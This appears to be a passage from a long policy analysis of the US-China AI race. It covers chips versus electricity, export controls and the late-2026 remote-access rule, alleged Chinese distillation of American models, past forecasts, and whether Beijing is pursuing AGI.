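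### Why electricity does not replace chips

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. According to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, China added 540 gigawatts in 2025 and the United States added 54. Because data centres use a great deal of power, many people conclude that China will eventually win the AI race.

Qian replies that China has less electricity per person than the United States and that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's supply. Neither point is very strong. SAN cites a forecast that American data centres will need 9% of the country's electricity by 2030. The same amount would be 4 or 5% of what China generates, which China could probably spare.

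Her better point is that a data centre needs both power and chips, and whichever runs out first sets the limit:

usable computing power = the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (electricity × calculations per unit of electricity)

Suppose a country has 50 gigawatts of power available for AI chips, but its chips draw only five when they all run at once. Building another power station would not let the country run more AI, because it has no more chips to plug in. It would need ten times as many chips to use the power it already has.

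Cheap electricity does let China run less efficient chips, which need more power for the same work. Electricity also matters because America may not have enough. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, calls energy and transmission the main constraint on new data centres outside China. If American chips sit idle for lack of power, the gap could narrow even if China's position stayed the same. The Freedom Frequency essay adds that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip problem. Qian is right about the next year or two, but over a decade electricity could matter a great deal.

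### Researchers, data and money

Prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian answers with a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Chinese companies also pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and their shortage of computing power gives researchers less freedom to try out ideas.

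Qian's study follows people who had already moved, so it can't show whether new ones are still coming. According to SAN, the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone, so it had fallen by less than half before then. One year of low arrivals does little to a workforce that took decades to build, so her short-run conclusion still holds. If arrivals stay low, though, America will lose a large source of talent, since Chinese-born researchers made up 35.7% of its top AI researchers in 2025.

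Chinese and American developers train their models on much the same, mostly Western, text. This weakens the argument that China has an advantage in data because its government collects huge amounts of it and its law protects privacy less. Developers rely mainly on text from the internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Much of the rest of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat, which outsiders can't search and whose owners seldom share it.

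Raw text has also become less important. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text (pretraining), then refine it with specialised examples and exercises (post-training). Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%. Footage from street cameras is little help in teaching a model to repair software, but it might be more useful for robots, which some Chinese researchers are betting on.

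China has less money for AI than the United States, though the state adds to what companies spend. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, lists an $8.2 billion state fund for start-ups and tens of billions of dollars in private investment. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone was to cost between $100 billion and $500 billion. RAND also found that China had wasted some of its support by allocating chips to companies inefficiently. More money would help Chinese developers hire people and buy training data, but it wouldn't get them the chips that no one is allowed to sell them.

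### How export controls work, and where they leak

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Limits on chip-making machines are meant to keep China from easily producing its own, and the controls also cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, widened them in October 2023. BIS had judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other. It replaced that measure with performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licensing rules to more countries to stop companies shipping chips to China through them.

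Huawei's history suggests that the controls slowed it down. In 2019 it designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the world's most powerful, and TSMC made it. Huawei then lost access to TSMC and, by McGuire's account, made no AI chips until 2024, when it produced a substantially worse one. McGuire adds that TSMC also made many of the parts in Huawei's later chips, and that Huawei obtained them illegally, so Chinese factories can do less than even Huawei's recent output suggests.

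Smuggling is one way banned chips reach China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, from the summer of 2025, put the value of those that had entered since April at $1 billion. The chip shortage still caused problems, especially in running models for customers. Kimi K2 was so slow after its release that Moonshot AI apologised online.

Renting chips is a bigger leak in the export controls, and for a long time it seemed to be legal. A Chinese company couldn't buy the best chips, but it could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier BIS advice that the rules did not cover such services because nobody was shipping anything to the user. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia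 had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power from American-controlled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so splitting one training run between two sites doesn't avoid the limit. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia,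 Thailand and Brazil also need licences. BIS also claims that large rentals had been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

### The reported effects in late 2026

Within two weeks, reports of delays appeared. Anonymous sources told Reuters, in an article carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI, which rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers, expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to them. It had reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and was looking for suppliers in Europe.

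The rule can't have caused all of this. It had been in force for only about a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and one of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Moonshot AI estimated what would happen if it lost all access, but BIS was still deciding on licences case by case. Data centres already serving Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

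If the forecasts are right, the lag will grow. A company that releases one major model a year instead of two falls a further six months behind before each release. China as a whole would be harmed less, because it has many developers and the rule doesn't affect them equally. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot AI and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than companies that combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

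Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cited Z.ai's GLM-4.5 as proof that the controls had failed, partly because the model ran on only eight Nvidia chips. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and by November 2026 Z.ai's next flagship model was late, reportedly in part because of the controls.

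The critics may still be right in the longer run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that he expected the gap to widen in the near term, but that moving to Chinese chips could make it harder for Washington to put pressure on the industry later. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. The evidence suggests that the gap will stay the same or widen in 2027. After that, the gap depends mostly on Chinese chip production, which nobody has forecast reliably.

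### What distillation can do for a follower

Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's progress without the leader's costs. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers and, when available, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar output. It doesn't have to pay experts to write good examples or discover by trial and error which training exercises work.

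Copying a stronger model's answers doesn't by itself take a follower past the leader, because the stronger model can't supply correct solutions to problems it can't solve. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the White House acknowledged in an April 2026 memo on Chinese distillation that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026): "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

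Bessent's "never" doesn't follow, because a developer can combine the strengths of several models and then improve the result with its own methods. It can have a model practise, without a teacher model, on mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. But large-scale practice requires a lot of computing power, so the shortage of chips still limits the follower.

Chan similarly argues that blocking distillation would hurt developers soonest, because they use the copied data in post-training, when they update existing models. Losing rented chips would hurt them later but more seriously, because a new flagship model needs a large pretraining run.

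### The American allegations and the answers to them

In a joint advisory published on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory described distillation as the core of their strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

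Moonshot AI allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. By mid-2026, Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies hid their locations by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests across pools of paid accounts. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

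American companies had made similar accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

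China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and said that distillation was common practice, including among American companies. Those two answers don't fit together very well, since the ministry was defending a practice it also denied. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, and Moonshot AI declined to comment to the news agency AFP. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, which could be true even if the company had also used distillation.

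Outside researchers complained in July that nobody had produced evidence for the claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The advisory supplied more detail two months later. But counts of accounts and requests are evidence of access, and they don't show how much of a model's ability came from copying. Billions of tokens is also a small amount compared with the trillions that developers use in pretraining, which fits Chan's view that distillation mainly helps at the later stage.

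The best test of how much distillation matters is what happens when companies can no longer do it. Reuters' sources said that better defences had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and that Moonshot AI had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. If those accounts are accurate, distillation mattered a good deal, and American defences will only work well if every leading company adopts them.

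### DeepSeek R1 and the record of forecasts

In 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI. They cited the weakness of Chinese language models, their dependence on foreign research and chips, and the burden of censorship. They were right that China would continue to lag and that chips would hold it back. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since then. But they underestimated how fast a country that relies on others' technology can advance, and censorship didn't stop Chinese developers from releasing models that people around the world wanted to use.

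Estimates in 2024 were less accurate. In May of that year Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. Epoch AI later measured it at 14 months. If Schmidt meant how long China would need to reach the American level of May 2024, his estimate was even less accurate, because DeepSeek released R1 only eight months after he spoke. R1's arena rating was close to that of OpenAI's o1, which had not yet come out when Schmidt made his estimate.

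R1 shocked investors in January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. People had believed that a little-known Chinese company could not have the money or chips to build such a model. R1 showed that they were wrong, and that a small, skilled team could reproduce a new method within months.

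Many then concluded the opposite, that chips hardly mattered. They relied heavily on a training cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek reported for V3, the model on which it built R1. That figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The American agencies now add that it left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Some accounts claim that DeepSeek used Chinese chips, but The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* described its models in June 2025 as heavily tuned for Nvidia hardware. The same article reported that DeepSeek's next model was on hold because Nvidia chips had become scarce in China, and that the company's head was unhappy with the model's performance.

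The same overreaction has followed later releases. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Daily Maverick called it "an even bigger deal" than R1, but CAISI then found V4 Pro about eight months behind. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chinese developers are most visible just after a release, when their lag is shortest. RAND forecast in June 2025 that China would probably remain "at least a close second place", which has held up better than most forecasts.

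### Whether an authoritarian system can innovate

Some of the early confidence rested on an older idea that a country whose ruling party controls so much can copy inventions but not make them. Mint's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, from January 2026, defends a milder version. It argues that the Communist Party can concentrate resources and produce an occasional success like DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik. But it says an industrial revolution takes a long series of innovations that build on each other, and that no such revolution has ever begun outside a democratic capitalist country.

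There have been only a few industrial revolutions, so the pattern may not mean much. The article's main figures are the US and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing power, about 75% and 15%. But the article attributes China's shortage to export controls, and a shortage that foreign governments impose isn't evidence about whether the Chinese system can innovate. Huawei's 2019 chip design, which was ahead of Nvidia's on paper, suggests that it can.

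Other writers argue that authoritarian rule helps China. An essay that SoylentNews reposted in August 2026 credits China's progress partly to weak privacy protection and to local communities' inability to block power stations and data centres. That explains why China can build quickly, but not its progress on algorithms, and building quickly is less useful to AI developers while they lack chips.

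There is better evidence that party rule does specific kinds of harm. Beijing's crackdown on technology entrepreneurs, which began in 2020, made them more cautious. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips before the chips were good enough, and the failed attempt delayed its next model. But RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies, which compete fiercely with each other. China can innovate in AI, but nobody knows whether it could keep a lead if it ever gained one, because Chinese developers have faced both party rule and a chip shortage for as long as anyone has measured the gap.

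## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

The argument that the United States can't risk slowing down depends on a rival trying to win. Few people doubt that the Chinese government wants China to be strong in AI, but it could want that without wanting AGI, or want AGI without minding whether the United States gets there first. The race that Aschenbrenner described requires a Chinese government that wants to reach AGI before the United States and use it to dominate.

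Rendall and colleagues quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), a book chapter in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes another passage, in which he nevertheless finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader turn its advantage into lasting global power.

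In early 2025, ChinaTalk set out the arguments as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doesn't. It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. Some of the evidence has changed since then.

### What would count as evidence

Outsiders can't observe the Chinese leadership's meetings, so they have to look for actions that a state racing to AGI would probably take.

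| Evidence | What a racing state would probably do | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Make AGI a goal, with a date and someone responsible | A government can leave a secret goal out of a published plan |
| Spending | Put very large sums into training the most capable models | Much AI spending pays for running chatbots or building robots |
| Computing power | Gather scarce chips for one or a few projects | Some researchers expect AGI to need fewer chips |
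| Secrecy | Stop laboratories from publishing their best models and methods | Companies also keep secrets from competitors |
| Statements | Describe AGI as a contest that the country must win | Leaders choose their words to suit the audience |

How much a piece of evidence counts depends on how likely it would be if China were racing, compared with how likely it would be if China weren't:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if racing ÷ chance of the evidence if not racing)

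A Chinese AI plan that leaves out AGI is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it, because a racing government might well conceal its aim. For example, a reader might start out thinking it equally likely that China is racing and that it isn't, and put the chance of such an omission at 60% if China is racing and 90% if it isn't. After she reads the plan, the odds that China is racing fall from 1:1 to 2:3, which lowers her estimate from 50% to 40%.

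A missing data centre would be stronger evidence for her, because a state can't easily hide hundreds of thousands of chips and their power supply. She might put the chance of seeing no such build-up at 10% if China is racing and 90% if it isn't. Seeing none would then lower her estimate that China is racing from 40% to 7%. The percentages are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. But it shows why it is a mistake to argue at length about a phrase in a speech and ignore where the chips are.

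### AGI in Chinese plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to bring the country's AI to a "world-leading" level by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, does not include AGI in its list of what the plan called for: research breakthroughs, more trained people, AI in more industries, new laws and publicity for China's progress.

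The plan also set a target of one trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2030. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (Obsolete, November 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely converts this to about $190 billion in current dollars and compares it with a commercial forecast that the American AI market would reach $224 billion in 2030. On that forecast, China's AI industry would still be smaller than America's if China met its target exactly. The target looks like ordinary industrial policy. Whichever side cites it, the plan is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, because the State Council wrote it more than five years before ChatGPT came out and almost everyone in the field has changed their mind about AI since.

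In spring 2023, the Communist Party's Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), the first time China's top leaders had used the term. This is better evidence for people who believe China is trying to reach AGI first, because translators usually render the term as "artificial general intelligence". But 通用 means "general-purpose", and the phrase can equally describe a chatbot that handles many tasks, as opposed to a system that only recognises faces. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term in this second sense. Chinese officials rely on such articles to work out what a decision means.

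The Believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI that spring, so the Politburo must have discussed it too. Perhaps it did, but we can't settle the matter from the term alone, and how officials acted on it is more useful evidence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made "AGI" a priority in a round of funding, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programmes, but the details were mostly about healthcare, government services and self-driving cars. This suggests that officials did not think the Politburo had ordered a race to human-level AI.

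The ambiguity could also hide a real ambition, because a translator who always writes "general-purpose AI" would do so even when a Chinese leader meant AGI. Gao Wen, the head of a large state-backed laboratory, was clearer in *People's Daily* in February 2025, where he wrote of a transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers. Gao once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, so his opinion carries some weight. But he is a scientist who would benefit from a large state programme, and an opinion article isn't a government decision.

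Two more recent plans are better evidence. The AI+ initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Its main purpose is to get industries to use AI, so as to help the economy and offset an ageing population, and its deadlines are for adoption. *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that the plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully fledged "AI economy" by 2035.

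China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths" towards general artificial intelligence. Transformer reads this as a sign that the government hasn't committed itself to any approach. That seems right, because a government in a hurry would name a path. But the phrase appears in the country's main economic plan, so the government has at least some interest in AGI.

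The omission from AI+ is also more telling than an omission from a speech would be. A president can leave out of a speech anything he doesn't want foreigners to hear, but ministries and provinces use a plan to decide what to fund, and they can't pursue a goal they haven't been told about. A secret programme could exist outside the published plans, but it would have to operate without the help of most of the Chinese state.

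### Computing power and money

According to an article in Transformer, a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which it has made no concerted move to do. ChinaTalk also found no such move in early 2025. Xi had spoken in the abstract about mobilising the country as it did for "two bombs, one satellite", Mao's programme to build nuclear weapons and reach space, but he hadn't applied the idea to AGI.

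This standard is applied more strictly to China than to America. The American government hasn't centralised computing power either; private companies own the big clusters. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, which would be strange for a government determined to win. If a country can race through its companies, the lack of a Chinese state project doesn't show that China isn't racing.

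The Believer argues that China hasn't built large clusters because it doesn't have the chips, and that it would build them if it did. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them across many small data centres and often left them idle. Neither can prove their case from the number of chips, because either a chip shortage or a lack of interest in concentrating chips would produce small clusters.

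When the United States relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, China could have bought as many as Washington would license. Instead, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 Brookings commentary by Kyle Chan. A government that believed AGI was two or three years away, and that the first to reach it would dominate the world, would probably not turn away the best chips it could get. The decision fits a government that is planning for the next decade, but it would also fit one that expects a long race and doesn't want to depend on American suppliers. It is therefore evidence that China doesn't see AGI as urgent, but weaker evidence that it isn't trying to get there first.

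Local building plans don't suggest a single national push either. *China, long seen as the world’s factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026. That would take about 25,000 of Huawei's next chips, if the city and Huawei count petaflops the same way. The headline calls the new centres "token factories", which suggests they are mainly for running models rather than training a much better one.

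The Skeptic's comparisons of spending have held up less well. In early 2025, Alibaba had just promised $52.4 billion over three years for data centres and other AI infrastructure, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had each spent 3 to 4.5 times that yearly amount in 2024. By late 2026, OhmyNews reported, ByteDance was raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, more than Alibaba's three-year total. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, had called profit margins a secondary goal, and the company was issuing about $10 billion in new shares to pay for AI infrastructure.

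American spending has grown too. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced a total of $650 billion for 2026, about nine times ByteDance's figure. Much of ByteDance's money must go on serving customers, since use of its Doubao models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to 180 trillion tokens a day. Even so, it is now clear that Chinese companies are willing to spend heavily on AI.

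State money makes up a larger share of AI funding in China than in America. Recorded Future estimated in 2025 that government-led funding in China probably exceeded that of the American federal and state governments, while private investment was far greater in America. The largest announcement was a Bank of China programme worth one trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. When the bank's chairman launched it, he called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. But the programme also covers robots, drones, new materials and AI in biological manufacturing, and state banks seldom like to lend for speculative research.

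### What the laboratories want

The heads of several Chinese laboratories have said they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), spoke of research on superintelligence and of an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Wu of Alibaba called it his company's ultimate goal. These statements all date from early 2025 or before, but they undermine any claim that nobody in China is interested in AGI.

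Wu defined AGI as AI that can do more than 80% of what humans can. He argued that because wages make up half of the world's economic output, AGI would create the world's largest industry. This is a commercial argument that an American chief executive could have made, and it has nothing to do with China's power over other countries.

Others in the industry were less keen. Robin Li of Baidu thought the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI had stopped trying to compete by building its own large models. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had called believers in AGI delusional, but after the success of R1 he said DeepSeek was almost making him one of them. Qian warns that American accounts of Chinese AI tend to treat a few examples as representative of the whole field, and a list of four ambitious company heads could easily be read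 that way.

The ambitious companies have also been short of money. Transformer estimates that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' late-2026 *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits and hesitated to back real innovation.

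A poor company can want AGI as much as a rich one. But a company that can't finance an attempt itself would need someone else to pay for it, which makes the state's attitude more important.

There is little support for inferring the state's attitude from the companies', though people often do. After R1's release, Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang, which the Believer takes as a sign of state backing. At the meeting with Xi, however, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. Li's meeting with Liang was supposedly about the government's annual report. In that report, the government promised wider use of AI models, including in phones and computers, but made no promises about AGI. The Skeptic also points out that an earlier premier praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, and that the crackdown on technology firms later targeted his company.

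The Chinese government's lack of interest in AGI makes a state race less likely, but it doesn't rule out AGI being developed in China. A company might reach AGI without any state plan, which is how most Americans expect it to happen in their own country. If DeepSeek did so, the Chinese government could take control of the result within days, whatever it had planned before.

### Other routes to AGI

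The evidence so far, from chips and money, counts strongly against a race only if AGI requires what American companies think it requires. Most people in Silicon Valley expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models on ever more chips. Chinese researchers hold a wider range of views. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, believe AGI must be embodied, meaning it has to learn by acting in the physical world. Local programmes have also backed AI modelled on the brain and AI that reasons about cause and effect.

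A country following such a route could be racing without building a 100,000-chip cluster. In the earlier example, the chance of seeing no such cluster in a racing China might then be 70% instead of 10%. A reader whose estimate had fallen to 40% after looking at the plans would then lower it to 34% instead of 7%. Much of the sceptics' case therefore depends on the assumption that a racing country would probably need a cluster that large, which they seldom argue for.

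Some evidence fits this route. Chan notes that the latest five-year plan made embodied AI a target industry, and Chinese companies are trying to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. China also has an obvious advantage in making them. But the government had good reasons to want robots anyway, because China has a shrinking workforce and the world's largest manufacturing industry. An outside observer couldn't tell whether the robots were being built to work in factories or to reach AGI.

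The embodied route is also a weak reason to fear that China will soon win the race to AGI. Most researchers who believe in it think today's methods are further from AGI than Americans suppose, so they have little reason to hurry. The Skeptic adds that many past AI research programmes were supposed to lead to AGI but didn't work. The researchers could still be right about the science, in which case American companies would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong route. That would be a reason to look more closely at Chinese robotics research, which few studies of the AI race do.

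Chan thinks Chinese companies are competing instead to make models efficient, get people to use them and put them into machines. He attributes this to government policy and the shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the strategy suits China's strengths in industry and its supply of specialised data. Neither explanation shows that Chinese companies would make the same choice if they had as many chips as Google.

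### Secrecy

During the nuclear arms race, governments classified the research and guarded the materials, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing comparable in AI. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, with technical reports on how they built them. Premier Li reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at the World Internet Conference in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

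China lets its AI companies give models away, which is good evidence that it isn't guarding a breakthrough, since a state that expected a decisive advantage from its laboratories would be foolish to share their technology. It is weaker evidence about how China would treat a breakthrough, because a follower has less to lose by openness than a leader does. Free models win users abroad and make it harder for American companies to charge for theirs, and those companies learn little from a model six months behind their own. China might become more secretive if its companies took the lead.

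### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and in November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the parts recommending that the United States race to build it. It did describe China's wish to lead the world in AI and to make its industry less vulnerable to American controls, but this shows that China is pursuing AGI only if one assumes that a government with those aims must also want AGI.

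Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. It defined AGI, in one sentence, both as AI that is as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. These mistakes are embarrassing for a commission that is asking for a wartime effort, and the muddled definition leaves it unclear what the programme should build. But they don't show that the commission is wrong about what China wants.

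Lovely's evidence about China was not much stronger than the commission's. It consisted of the 2017 plan, a party document from July 2024 that mentioned AI safety, and Xi's call for cooperation at a meeting with President Biden. Lovely admitted that leaders exaggerate their goodwill, and he was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. He argued, rightly, that a commission asking for something so expensive and dangerous should have had evidence.

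The commission's failure also suggests that there was no strong public evidence in 2024 that China was racing to AGI. Its members wanted to persuade Congress and had the staff and time to look for proof, so they would probably have found and used such evidence if it existed. They might have known of secret intelligence that they couldn't print, but Helberg didn't claim so, and he didn't reply when Lovely asked him about it.

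In a response supporting Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reported the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had just met investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were confident that China could copy whatever the Americans achieved and then make it more cheaply, as it had with electric cars. Nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on training a model without clear approval from the top.

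This is one traveller's secondhand account. It is more credible than most because Hsu had long argued that China was about to overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions. But he made his trip before R1 came out, and both the spending and the mood have changed since. The strategy he described has changed less. Chinese companies have followed American ones by about seven months and have never taken the lead.

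Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. In this scenario, Chinese leaders would realise their mistake, declare an emergency and start their own race, knowing that AGI is possible and having a good idea of how to build it. America would have a year to attack China's laboratories, persuade the rest of the world to ban rival AGIs, or just benefit from some economic growth before the rivals arrived. Gwern doubted that anyone in Washington had chosen between these options. Someone who believes that AGI confers an immediate and decisive advantage would answer that a year is plenty. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics and supporters agreed completely about China, they would still have to argue about whether a year's lead is enough.

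### Statements from late 2026

Chinese leaders spoke about AI more often in the second half of 2026, as the two governments began formal talks. In July, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. China's economic planning agency had already made the same comparison in *People's Daily*. Whole economies adopted all three technologies gradually, and no country gained lasting control of the world by getting them first. But Britain benefited considerably from steam, so the comparison is less modest than it sounds. Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", which suggests that he sees AI as more than a factory tool.

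Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted Xi's attendance at the conference as a sign that Beijing was making AI central to its geopolitical strategy. Xi's proposals support that reading. He called for AI to be a "symphony" of many countries instead of one country's solo performance, and later offered the BRICS group of emerging economies a shared open-source community and cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China is plainly competing over whose AI the world uses and who writes the rules, and it can do well in that competition without reaching AGI first.

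The American summary of the talks during Xi's state visit to Washington in September used "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term and that AI was still developing. The reply politely avoided both adopting the word and objecting to it. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry said that China was willing to keep up the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

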